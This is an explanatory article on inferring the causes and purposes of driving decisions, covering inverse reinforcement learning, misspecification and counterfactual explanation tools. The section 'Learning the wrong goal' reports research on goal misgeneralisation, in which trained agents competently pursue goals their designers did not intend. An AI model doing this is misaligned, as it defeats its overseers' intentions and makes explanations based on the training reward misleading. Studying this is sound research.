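An explainer could instead report how much of the set supports each answer. A would have moved left anyway if a was below 0.6, which covers 60% of its range. But this percentage depends on how one measures the set. If the share of the total weight that goes to clear road, a / (a + b), is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the figure becomes 71%. Lazzati and Metelli find a similar problem in a popular prior, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. This prior makes some policies more probable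 than others before anyone has seen any data, even though it looks neutral. They design their own priors to avoid favouring any policy.

### Could an explanation report every possible cause?

The explainer can avoid choosing a prior by running the twin-world comparison for every set of weights that fits the recording and reporting all the answers, without probabilities. If the answers are all the same, the explainer can report that answer without knowing the exact weights. Otherwise the explanation has to be conditional, as in the earlier lane-change example.

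The calculation is manageable when the reward is a weighted sum. If A picked the best action, each rejected action gives one inequality that the weights must satisfy. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems, can then check each action in the altered world to see whether any weights that satisfy all the inequalities would make that action the best. SimCARSv2 considers a limited number of speeds, lanes and times, so it could run these checks one by one. It currently returns a single set of weights, even when others fit equally well.

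This kind of report could also point to evidence that would settle the question, such as an earlier moment when A could have moved left behind a slow car.

The disadvantage is that one manoeuvre often rules out very little. The report would have to include both answers for the two drivers who made the same lane change with opposite priorities. A scene with many cars could produce a long list of possible causes, each with its own condition. Adding another metric can only lengthen the list, because all the old weights still fit if the new metric has a weight of zero.

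## What happens when the driver does not optimise the assumed reward?

An explanation that lists every cause its model allows can still omit the real one if the model is wrong about how the driver chooses. Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods assume that a driver cares only about the listed metrics, sees the scene as it really is, looks as far ahead as the model does, and usually picks the best action. Misspecification is a mismatch between such assumptions and the real driver.

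### One action with four possible causes

Suppose C brakes and A, the driver behind, holds speed and ends up dangerously close. Holding speed scores 1.0 for speed and 0.2 for headway, while slowing down would have scored 0.6 and 0.9. An explainer who makes the usual assumptions will infer that A's speed weight is above 0.64, because only a driver with a weight that high would prefer to hold speed.

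But suppose A's weights are really 0.3 on speed and 0.7 on headway. On those two metrics, slowing down had a reward of 0.81 and holding speed only 0.44, so something else must explain why A held speed. The table lists four possible explanations, with the rewards as A judged them at the time.

| Mismatch | What happened | Hold speed | Slow down | But-for cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing motive | A car was close behind, and A feared being hit | 0.92 | 0.87 | The tailgating |
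| False belief | C's brake lights had failed, so A thought C was still at its old speed | 0.93 | 0.88 | The failed lights |
| Short horizon | A spoken navigation instruction distracted A, who planned only one second ahead | 0.86 | 0.84 | The instruction |
| No optimising | A loud horn startled A, who froze | – | – | The horn |

The driver with a tailgater also puts a weight of 0.6 on the gap behind, which scores 0.8 for holding speed and 0.1 for slowing. With the failed lights, A expected a headway of 0.9 from holding speed and 1.0 from slowing. The distracted driver considered only the next second. In that second, slowing would have cut the speed score to 0.9 and raised headway only from 0.80 to 0.82.

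The explainer will miss all four causes. Removing the tailgater changes neither A's speed nor A's headway, and repairing the brake lights does not affect a simulated driver who already knows how fast C is going. The explainer will report that A cared more about speed than about a safe gap, which is false in all four cases. More recordings may not help, because a driver who often overlooks brake lights will look careless in most of them.

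An explainer can account for a missing motive by adding a metric for it, but someone has to think of the motive first. *SocialTraj* (2025), for example, uses maximum-entropy IRL to estimate a driver's social value orientation, which describes how much the driver takes other people's interests into account.

Economists often allow for motives and facts they can't observe. Rawat and Rust describe a standard approach that assumes people always choose the best action but know things the observer doesn't, so their choices only look random. This fits the driver with a tailgater if the recording doesn't show the car behind, but not the driver who was misled by the brake lights, because that driver knew less than the observer.

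### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from mistakes

Behaviour alone is not enough to learn a driver's reward and mistakes together, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a choice rule, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. For any behaviour and any reward, some choice rule produces that behaviour from that reward. For example, someone who stops at every red light might want to stop and be good at it, or want to drive through and be bad at it.

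Watching the person in more situations would not help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every one. A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, the principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the choice rule. They find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

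- The driver wants nothing, and the choice rule produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.
- The driver wants only to do exactly what they do, and always picks the action they want most.
- The driver wants to do anything except what they do, and always picks the action they want least.

Each of these explanations is only a little longer than a description of the behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because a program could compute the behaviour from the explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify how strong each bias is.

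Reversing both the driver's reward and the rule for choosing actions hardly lengthens an explanation, because it adds only two minus signs. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a driver who wants to avoid crashes from one who wants to crash but always chooses the actions least likely to cause one. These results assume that explanations are written in a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short.

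If the driver does not optimise the assumed reward, this threatens the purpose given in an explanation more than the cause. A driver who wants to crash but always fails behaves exactly like a careful one in every scene, including the one where C does not brake, so the but-for test gives the same result for both. The cause becomes uncertain when the explainer has seen only part of the driver's behaviour. A careless driver who saw C slowing and a careful driver who did not would both have kept their speed in the recording, but only the careful one would have slowed if C's brake lights had worked.

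### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

Inferring a driver's reward weights requires assuming a rule for how the driver chooses actions, and that rule will rarely be exactly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors in the rule matter when the observer has unlimited data from one environment. They ask whether the inferred reward leads to the same best plans as the true reward, and whether it ranks all possible plans in the same order.

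| Assumed choice rule | When are the best plans still right? | When is the whole ranking still right? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver always picks the best action | Only if the assumption is exactly true | Not guaranteed even then |
| Boltzmann rationality: the driver picks better actions exponentially more often | If the driver can take any action but takes the best ones most often | If only the assumed amount of randomness is wrong |
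| Maximum causal entropy: similar, but the driver also values keeping options open | No simple condition | If only the assumed amount of randomness is wrong |

The Boltzmann model's tolerance is useful but limited. Suppose a driver values braking at 3 points, holding speed at 2 and accelerating at 0, but brakes 60% of the time and does each of the others 20% of the time. The Boltzmann formula implies that braking is worth 1.1 points more than either alternative, and that the alternatives are equally good.

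The explainer has correctly identified the driver's favourite action, which is enough to predict the usual choice in that scene. But if the scene changed so that braking was no longer attractive, the driver's choice could depend on how they compare holding speed with accelerating, and the explainer would have that comparison wrong.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Using the wrong discount factor is like assuming that a driver looks further ahead than they do. Using the wrong dynamics is like overlooking a driver's false belief, since a driver who hasn't noticed ice plans as if the tyres will grip. Panic and habit do little harm to the Boltzmann model if the driver still picks the best action most often, but a driver who regularly freezes in an emergency does not meet that condition. The theorems don't cover missing motives, because they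 assume that the true reward is among those the explainer considers.

Skalse and Abate initially presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), they measure the size of the errors and conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large ones. Their longer paper on partial identifiability singles out the discount factor and the dynamics as assumptions where this happens.

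These results describe what can go wrong, so the typical error may be smaller. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human choice caused large errors, but more accurate models reduced them. A more realistic model of the driver is therefore useful even if it is imperfect.

### Finding out what the driver noticed

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge one another's motives and often agree. They infer that people must share some assumptions not learned from observing behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. One example is that drivers don't want to crash. Howard's agency test relied on little more than this assumption and scored higher than the system with fitted weights.

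Other researchers build known human tendencies into the choice rule, such as a dislike of risk or an excessive preference for immediate rewards. Researchers can also learn the choice rule from data in a separate step, but Skalse and Abate report that those who tried this had significant practical difficulties.

The most direct evidence of a false belief concerns what the driver saw. An investigator could check whether C's brake lights worked, or use a camera that records where A was looking. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) instead try to infer from a driver's movements what the driver paid attention to.

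One method assumes that a driver plans with a simplified picture of the road that contains only some of the objects on it. Including an object takes effort but may lead to a better plan. Drivers also have attentional biases, so someone used to driving in southern California might tend to overlook ice. The method searches for the biases that make the observed path most probable.

Their simplest test is a simulated road with traffic cones, parked cars and two patches of ice. The agent gains 100 points for reaching its goal and loses 100 if it hits a parked car, which also ends the drive. Ice carries no penalty, but the agent has a 40% chance of slipping sideways on it. Three agents have this same reward but differ in how well they notice ice. The one that notices both patches avoids them, one with a moderate bias against noticing ice drives over the first patch, and one with a strong bias drives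 over both.

An explainer who assumed that the agent had seen the ice would get the reward badly wrong. Suppose avoiding a patch loses the agent 2 points, while crossing it carries a 20% chance of hitting a parked car. An agent that knowingly crossed it would have to consider the crash less than 10 points worse than reaching the goal, because 20% of 10 is 2. In the simulation, the crash is actually 200 points worse.

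Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents with known biases and tried to infer each agent's biases from 125 of its drives. They recovered the bias about cones more accurately than the one about parked cars. Overlooking a parked car has such bad consequences that an agent will usually attend to it despite a bias, so the bias seldom affects its path. The most dangerous kinds of inattention may therefore be the hardest to detect from ordinary driving.

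The method also assumes that the reward is known. If both the reward and the biases are unknown, we can't tell whether a driver who crosses the ice overlooked it or doesn't mind the risk. The researchers also applied the method to recorded scenes from the Waymo dataset, but the drivers whose attention they inferred were again artificial.

### How far ahead do drivers look?

Kim and colleagues inferred both a reward and a planning horizon from how the 47 people in their overtaking game drove. Their program trains four artificial drivers with the same reward and horizons of 2.4, 3.2, 4.0 and 4.8 seconds. Each adds up the rewards within its horizon and uses a learned estimate for later rewards. Another network then sets how much weight each artificial driver gets in each situation.

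The researchers tested the model on traffic scenarios that they had not used for training:

| Model | Correctly predicted actions |
|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL, with no limit on the horizon | 62.9% |
| One horizon of 2.4 seconds | 65.4% |
| A mix of horizons that stays the same within each episode | 67.5% |
| A mix of horizons that varies with the situation | 71.8% |

Letting the mix vary within an episode accounted for almost half of the total improvement. It accounted for a little under a third of the improvement in a separate game in which 52 people crossed a road on foot. Accuracy in that game was 54.9% with standard adversarial IRL, 61.7% with a mix fixed within each episode, and 64.7% with a mix that varied.

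These gains are weaker evidence that people's foresight changed. The network that sets the mix learns directly from people's actions, so it can improve its predictions by giving more weight to whichever artificial driver happens to behave most like them. When Kim and colleagues repeated the training, their estimates of how much each participant's horizon changed near the vehicle ahead were inconsistent between runs, with reproducibility of only 0.17 to 0.28. They describe the inferred horizon as a proxy and suggest testing it by putting people under time pressure.

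If the driver's horizon varies, a twin-world comparison needs to allow for it. In the highway game, longer horizons had more weight when there was a vehicle close ahead. Removing that vehicle could therefore change how far ahead the driver plans as well as what the driver sees. An explainer who used the same horizon in both worlds might predict the wrong plan even with the right reward.

### When the training reward is known

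An automated driver trained by reinforcement learning may not pursue the reward it was trained on, so knowing that reward may not explain how it drives. In this kind of training, a program drives in simulation and gradually adjusts its policy to earn more reward. Its engineers know the reward exactly, but it describes what the training encouraged, which may differ from what the finished policy pursues.

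Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained a policy that receives its own reward settings as an input. Ten settings, including weights on comfort and on keeping to the lane, changed at random before each training episode. The same network can therefore drive aggressively, normally or cautiously, depending on the settings. To check that each setting worked, the researchers changed one at a time in the normal driver:

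| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Speed limit halved | Average speed fell by 2.23 m/s |
| Collision penalty cut to a tenth | At-fault collisions rose from 3.7% to 4.9% |
| Comfort weight removed | Comfort violations rose from 0.62 to 5.12 per episode |
| Lane-centre weight removed | Average distance from the lane centre rose by 4.7 cm |
| Lane-alignment weight cut to about a fiftieth | Almost no change in alignment |

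Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the other reward terms largely determine lane alignment. A driver rewarded for reaching its goal without leaving the road or crashing will usually point along the lane anyway. Saying that the car pointed along the lane because of its alignment weight would therefore be misleading, even though that weight is part of its reward. The experiment cannot show whether the best behaviour was the same under both alignment weights or the network had failed to learn what the weight meant.

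Halving the speed limit raised comfort violations by 4.21 per episode, nearly as much as removing the comfort weight, probably because the car braked more often to stay within the limit. An explainer who noticed only the jerky ride might infer that the car's reward gave no weight to comfort, even though the comfort weight had not changed.

Even when the training reward is known, the policy may also fail to earn it in unfamiliar traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues trained other policies, with fixed rewards, by having each drive among copies of itself. In one comparison, a policy almost never caused collisions with its copies, but its collision rate was at least ten times higher among cars that followed a standard set of rules. Training for 100 billion steps did not close the gap. A planner that maximised the training reward would predict that the car avoids these crashes, so its prediction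 could be wrong when an altered scene contains unfamiliar behaviour.

### Learning the wrong goal

Those collisions could reflect a lack of skill. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in unfamiliar situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. This can happen when two goals earn the same reward throughout training.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents that had to find a coloured shape in a maze. An agent trained to reach a red cross earns its reward whether it has learnt to look for red things or for crosses. The researchers then put two objects in each maze, such as a red ring and a black cross, and recorded which one the agent reached first. The agents tended to follow shape more than colour, although the reward favoured neither.

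The choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using what amounts to the maximum-entropy formula for two options. In about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. In effect, they used the agent's behaviour to infer a new reward that described preferences the training reward had left open.

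An agent's earlier training also affected what it valued. Agents that learnt to reach one object and then trained on another often continued to value features of the first, even when the second shared none of them. Explaining such an agent's behaviour by its most recent training reward would leave out part of what it was pursuing.

Training on more varied environments does not necessarily prevent this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents trained on randomly varied grid-worlds still learnt unintended goals. Methods that concentrate training on environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result were more robust, but they did not always find the policy they were designed to find.

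These experiments used simple mazes and grids, so they don't show how often automated cars learn the wrong goal. But a car's behaviour could be ambiguous in the same way as that of the driver who moved left when C moved out of the lane. If the left lane was always clearer during training, a car rewarded for finding clear road might learn to prefer the left lane itself. An engineer who relied on the training reward would say the car changed lanes because C moved away, when it would have moved left anyway. Unlike an investigator with a recording of a human driver, the engineer could test this by putting the car beside a blocked left lane.

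## Can a driving decision be explained without inferring a reward?

An engineer who has an automated car's software can test directly whether C's braking caused the car to change lane. The engineer can edit the scene so that C keeps its speed, run the same software on it and see whether the car still changes lane. The result comes from the software that drives the car rather than a model of it, so a missing metric or a wrong planning horizon cannot distort it.

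To rerun the software on the edited scene, the engineer still has to assume how the other cars would behave and restore whatever the software remembered from earlier in the drive. If the software makes random choices, the engineer needs many reruns to estimate the probability of each action. But none of this involves the car's reward, and the rerun shows what the car would have done without showing its purpose. This fits the weak thesis that an explainer needs only whatever determines the counterfactual in question.

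### Questioning the software after a crash

*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool called soid for this kind of inquiry. An investigator starts from the car's logs, which record the scene as the software perceived it. If the software misread another car's signal, the investigator can see the error in the logs, but would have to infer the same error in a human driver. The investigator then changes some of the logged values, and soid works out what the program would have done.

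The tool translates the program into logical formulas, so it can check a range of scenes at once, such as every position of the other car within a metre or so. It can establish whether the automated car would have acted differently in at least one of those scenes or in all of them.

Their main example is a simulated crash at a junction. The automated car did not have right of way, but it detected a right-turn signal on the other car and pulled out. The other car went straight on and they collided. Judson and colleagues consider three programs that would all have pulled out: a reasonable one that relied on the signal, an impatient one that disregarded the risk, and one that seeks crashes, perhaps for insurance fraud. They point out that the same verbal explanation would fit the reasonable car and the crash-seeking one, namely that pulling out probably wouldn't cause a crash and would bring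 the car closer to its goal. Two counterfactual questions separate all three:

| Car | Could a different turn signal have kept it waiting? | If it had arrived first and the other car had not signalled, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Crash-seeking | No | Yes |

The crash-seeking car waits in order to lure the other car into its path.

Counterfactual actions can therefore be evidence for one purpose over another, but only among those the investigator has thought of. Suppose a bug reversed the order of arrival, so that a car waited when it arrived first and went when it arrived second, whatever the signals. It would give the same two answers as the crash-seeking car. More questions could expose the bug, but Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that no number of questions could rule out every alternative purpose. Judson and colleagues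 accept something close to this, treating purpose as a description that investigators infer from the facts afterwards, as courts already do with people.

All of this requires access to the program. A company can rerun the program in its own cars, and a court might order it to let others do so. A rival firm or a researcher with drone footage can't, and no one can rerun a human driver's thinking.

### A planner whose reward is known

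A car's purposes are easier to find when engineers have built it as a planner and written its reward themselves. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a system that takes advantage of this to explain the decisions of IGP2. IGP2 is a planner that predicts where other cars are heading, simulates sequences of manoeuvres and picks the best. Its reward components are forward acceleration, sideways acceleration, collisions, time to the destination and whether the car gets there.

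When a passenger asks about a manoeuvre, CEMA does the following:

1. It rolls the scene back to a moment before the manoeuvre.
2. It simulates 100 ways the scene could have continued, drawing the other cars' goals and routes at random from IGP2's predictions. A small adjustment gives unlikely behaviour some chance of appearing.
3. It records whether the automated car performs the manoeuvre in each simulated world, along with the reward components.
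4. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the manoeuvre from simple facts about the traffic, such as whether the car ahead slows, stops or turns. The facts with the largest coefficients become the mechanistic explanation.
5. It averages each reward component over the worlds with the manoeuvre and over the worlds without it. The components with the largest differences become the teleological explanation.

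CEMA's regression ranks events by how well they predict the manoeuvre across many possible worlds, whereas the but-for test gives a yes or no for each event. The ranking follows a psychological theory of how people choose which causes to mention. It can overrate an event that usually occurs alongside the actual cause. A car that is about to turn right nearly always slows first, so turning and slowing may predict a lane change equally well, even if the turn matters only because it makes the car slow down.

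Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four simulated scenarios:

- A car cuts in front of the automated car and slows down to turn right, and the automated car changes lane.
- At a junction, a car stops to wait for oncoming traffic before turning left, which lets the automated car pull out early.
- On a roundabout, a car moves to the right as if to leave at the next exit, and the automated car enters without waiting.
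- A car approaching a queue stops to leave a gap, and the automated car merges through it.

In the first scenario, CEMA explained that changing lane would shorten the journey because the other car would be slower. In the last, it could also explain that the automated car would have slowed down and given way if the other car had driven on. The main causes it gave stayed the same when the researchers added traffic, including in a version of the first scenario with 20 cars.

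CEMA's explanations agreed with expert explanations, but the expert ones came from the paper that introduced IGP2. CEMA also used IGP2's predictions to simulate the other drivers. The tests therefore show that CEMA can recover a planner's logic when it already has a good model of that planner. Making the predictions of other cars much vaguer changed the rankings little, which is somewhat reassuring, but these tests still used the correct planner.

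### Effects and purposes

CEMA's ranking of purposes has a gap. As published, the calculation compares the raw reward components and does not multiply them by the planner's weights. Suppose a lane change has these effects:

| Component | Effect of changing lane | Weight | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journey time | 4 seconds shorter | 0.1 per second | 0.4 |
| Braking | 1 metre per second squared gentler | 1.0 per metre per second squared | 1.0 |

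Gentler braking contributes more to the planner's choice, but CEMA would rank time first because the raw difference is 4 for time and 1 for braking. If the engineers recorded time in minutes, the difference for time would be 0.07 and CEMA would rank braking first, although the car would behave the same way.

Even a component with a weight of zero could top the list. If changing lane saved fuel, and the software tracked fuel but ignored it when choosing, the difference in fuel would still appear. Raw differences describe an action's effects, but weights are needed to show which of those effects the planner chose the action for. IGP2's engineers can easily fix this by looking up the weights. For a human driver, someone would have to infer them, which supports the strong thesis as far as purposes are concerned.

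The comparison can also mislead if the planner's choice depends on the traffic. A planner doesn't change lane at random, so the calculation differs from the randomised trial that Gyevnar and colleagues liken it to. Suppose the car ahead slows in half of the simulated worlds. In those worlds, the journey takes 22 seconds if the automated car changes lane and 30 if it stays. In the other half, it takes 21 seconds if the car changes lane and 20 if it stays. A planner that minimises journey time changes lane only when the car ahead slows, so the average journey takes 22 seconds with a lane change and 20 without. Changing lane therefore appears to add 2 seconds, although it saved 8 each time the planner did it. CEMA got the direction right in its own lane-change scenario, but comparing both actions within each simulated world would be more reliable.

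An explanation can cite parts of the planner other than the reward. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) work with Markov decision processes, which specify the possible situations, the actions, the chance of each result and the rewards. They convert the planner's whole calculation into a structural causal model and look for causes in any part of it. If a car waits behind a stationary lorry, the cause might be the lorry, the reward for avoiding risk or a high estimated chance that the lorry will soon move. The method identifies exactly where a decision came from, but it needs the whole model. Nashed and colleagues note that a network that has learnt its policy by reinforcement learning doesn't contain an explicit reward to examine.

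### What passengers think of the explanations

To compare CEMA with people, Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 participants to explain the automated car's behaviour in their own words, and kept 25 of the best explanations for each scenario. Another 200 participants then rated a mix of these and CEMA's explanations on a five-point scale. CEMA's explanations had an estimated average rating of 3.31, and the human ones scored 0.16 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. When the survey did not reveal which explanations came from the car, the human ones scored significantly lower.

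Half of the 200 participants answered questions about their trust in self-driving cars before they saw any explanations, and the other half afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group, which was statistically significant but small. Agreement that the cars' decisions are predictable rose most, from 3.10 to 3.33. Wariness hardly changed, from 3.88 to 3.84.

These participants saw human explanations as well as CEMA's, so the design can't show which kind raised their trust. People who gave CEMA's explanations higher ratings trusted the cars more, but they may have liked the explanations because they already trusted the cars. Several participants commented that they would prefer more cautious driving, and a good explanation of a risky manoeuvre may only make the risk clearer.

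### Letting a language model ask the questions

CEMA needs a probabilistic model of the traffic, which isn't always available. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor, AXIS, that needs only a simulator in which the cars follow their policies and an operator can override them. The operator is a language model, which can add or remove a car, make a car do something else at a given time, or query what a car was doing. It drafts an explanation after each simulation and can continue for up to ten rounds before writing the final version.

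The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios, some of which included irrational drivers or hidden vehicles. A sixth model, Claude 3.5, scored each explanation for correctness by comparing it with the researchers' own. It also used the explanations to predict a car's goal and next action from four options. In the table, the first figure is for the language model alone and the second is for the same model with AXIS.

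| Language model | Correctness (1 to 5) | Goals predicted | Next actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

With no explanation, Claude correctly predicted 56% of the goals and 53% of the next actions. Simulation helped most with goals, but predictions of the next action got worse for three of the five models.

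The correctness scores are biased in AXIS's favour. It produced an explanation in every round, and the researchers reported the round with the best combination of correctness and preference scores, as judged by the same model. They had no such choice of explanations for the language model alone. Most of the gains in correctness are also no more than about twice the standard errors, which were around 0.3. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so a current one might do better with or without the simulator.

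The wording of the explanations reveals more than the scores. In one scenario, a car changes lane after another cuts in front of it. DeepSeek-R1 removed the other car, a direct but-for test, and found that the lane change disappeared. Its explanation was that the car moved only to avoid the other vehicle, while o4-mini's was that the car moved to keep up its speed and get past the junction. Both treated the other car's manoeuvre as the cause but gave different purposes for the lane change. AXIS gives the language model the reward components after each simulation, but nothing forces the model to weigh them as the planner does.

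### Counting what a car usually does

CEMA and AXIS both need to simulate the driver. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) use only recordings in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*. They consider it an advantage that their method needs neither the reward function nor any assumption about how the car decides.

Researchers took 830 scenes of about 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a set of urban recordings from a test vehicle. They reduced every moment to a state described by 11 facts, such as the car's rough speed and whether there was a crossing or a pedestrian ahead. Then they counted how often the car took each action in each state, and which state followed. The result is a policy graph, a map of states joined by actions and their probabilities.

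Next, the researchers wrote a list of desires that the car might have. Each consists of a set of states and the actions that would satisfy the desire there. The desire to let a pedestrian cross, for example, applies when the car is moving towards a crossing with a pedestrian in front, and braking or stopping satisfies it. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), which introduced the method, defines the intention to fulfil a desire as the total probability of all the paths that end in its fulfilment:

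intention = sum over paths of (probability of the path × probability of the desired action at its end)

Montese and colleagues attribute an intention to the car when this figure exceeds 0.5. They could attribute at least one intention 75.7% of the time, and the expected probability that the car would fulfil an attributed intention was 92.0%. Both percentages measure how regular the car's behaviour is. If a car usually brakes at crossings with pedestrians, the method will correctly predict that it is about to brake, whether it brakes to protect the pedestrians or to avoid a fine.

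An explanation depends on the list of desires as much as a reward depends on its list of metrics. In one scene, a vehicle cuts in and the automated car brakes almost to a halt. The list included no desire to avoid collisions. The best explanation the method could find was that braking had a 20% chance of raising the intention to move left by 0.008. Accelerating to the right would have had the same chance of raising another intention by 0.411, so braking looked like a poor choice. Montese and colleagues suggest that the car was probably pursuing a desire they had left out.

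Montese later identified a deeper problem. The intention figure mixes how much an agent wants something with how feasible it is. Suppose two drivers are stuck behind lorries. One tries to change lane 90% of the time and finds room on 60% of those attempts, while the other tries 60% of the time and finds room on 90%. Both have an intention of 0.54, although the first tries much more often.

To fix this, Montese proposes calculating the highest intention a driver could reach by always choosing the best action for that desire. This "potential intention" is 0.6 for the first driver and 0.9 for the second, so the first driver achieves 90% of what is possible and the second 60%. These percentages measure effort better, but they still don't show what either driver would give up to change lane. The second driver may try less often because the lorry in front is faster.

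With a policy graph, one can roughly estimate what the car would have done without the pedestrian by looking up what it usually does in the same state with no pedestrian. If the software hasn't changed between recordings, this is at least evidence about the same driver. But the 11 facts leave out a great deal, including the colour of traffic lights, which the nuScenes maps do not contain, so two states that differ only in the pedestrian may come from scenes that differ in other ways too.

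### Replacing the reward layer with concepts

Some planners contain a learned reward that nobody can interpret. The car company Motional trained such a planner by inverse reinforcement learning on 80 hours of human driving. A neural network calculates a reward for each of 146 candidate trajectories, based on how closely the trajectory resembles human driving, and the planner follows the trajectory with the highest reward.

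In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) replaced this network's last layer, which calculates the reward. Their version, CW-Net, first assigns probabilities to named concepts such as "close to cyclist", and a new layer calculates the reward from these probabilities alone. They trained the new parts to recognise the concepts and to copy the original planner's choices. CW-Net drove almost exactly as well as the original in simulation. Because the reward is calculated from the concepts, they help produce every decision. However, on average only 23% of the concepts that the network reported were actually present.

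Kenny and colleagues then tested the system in a real car on private roads. The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver thought the cone was the reason. CW-Net's display showed a rise in "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. The team took the cone away and the car stopped in the same place. This physical but-for test ruled out the cone, but it didn't establish what had made the network detect a vehicle. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can't explain why it recognises a concept.

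In another test the car stopped near a passenger pick-up area. The display suggested that parked cars were the cause, and the car drove on once the driver had moved it away from them. This test used a variant in which the concepts ran alongside the original planner and described its decisions without influencing them.

The car also stopped safely for a cyclist while the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The planner was not taking the cyclist into account and had chosen paths on which the car would have hit them, but a separate set of safety rules overrode it. A perfect account of the planner's reward would therefore have given the wrong explanation for the stop. This is a good reason to rerun the whole software, as Judson and colleagues do, and not just the planner.

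In an online study, 120 people watched recordings of the three events and rated their agreement with the driver's mistaken first impression on a seven-point scale. Those who saw CW-Net's explanations averaged 3.37, compared with 5.46 for those who saw a generic explanation. CW-Net's explanations helped people reject a wrong cause, but the study did not test whether people could identify the right one. The concepts also do not express a purpose. "Approaching stopped vehicle" describes a situation, and the reward behind it measures only resemblance to human driving.

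### Why people want a purpose anyway

An explainer who has established what caused a driving decision, but not its purpose, may be tempted to add a purpose. In the study of purpose attribution described at the start, Gyevnar and colleagues found that how much an explanation seemed to concern the car's goals best predicted how good raters thought it was, ahead of how much it mentioned other road users or the road layout. It also best predicted whether raters felt that the explanation helped them judge when to trust the car.

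However, the raters could not check the stated purposes because, unlike the people who wrote the explanations, they did not know the car's destination. The high ratings therefore show that people like to hear a purpose, and they would probably have liked a plausible false one too. The scenes were animations, and the researchers were not testing explanations of any particular driving software. Gyevnar and colleagues add that all the participants were in the United States, and that it is still unknown whether such explanations help people predict what a car will do.

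They also warn that, after a crash, a company could describe its car as having wanted to avoid a pedestrian, which would draw attention to the car as if it were a person and away from the people who designed it. An explanation that cites only the rerun would be less satisfying but harder to misuse in this way.

### Access, counterfactuals and purposes

The approaches differ mainly in what the explainer has to have. The last row is Howard's system, for comparison.

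| Approach | What the explainer needs | Counterfactuals it can answer | Does it state a purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the software | The program and its logs | Any scene the explainer can specify | No, but the answers can rule some purposes out |
| CEMA | The planner's reward components and a model of the traffic | What the car would do if others acted differently | Yes, though a correct ranking needs the weights |
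| AXIS | A simulator with the cars' policies, and a language model | What would happen if a car were absent or acted differently | Yes, in the language model's own words |
| Policy graphs | Many recordings and a list of desires | Only comparisons with similar recorded situations | Yes, if the right desire is on the list |
| CW-Net | The planner's network and labelled training data | None directly, but it suggests what to test | No, it names a situation |
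| SimCARSv2 | One recording, a simulator and a list of metrics | What the driver would do without another car's action | Yes, as reward weights |

Most of these methods can't be used on a recording of a single manoeuvre by a human driver, because there is no program to rerun, no known reward and too little data for a policy graph. Howard's agency test can still be used, since it assumes only that drivers want to avoid crashes. But if holding speed behind C would have led to a crash, the test gives the same causal link whether the driver would have changed lane anyway or did so only because C braked.
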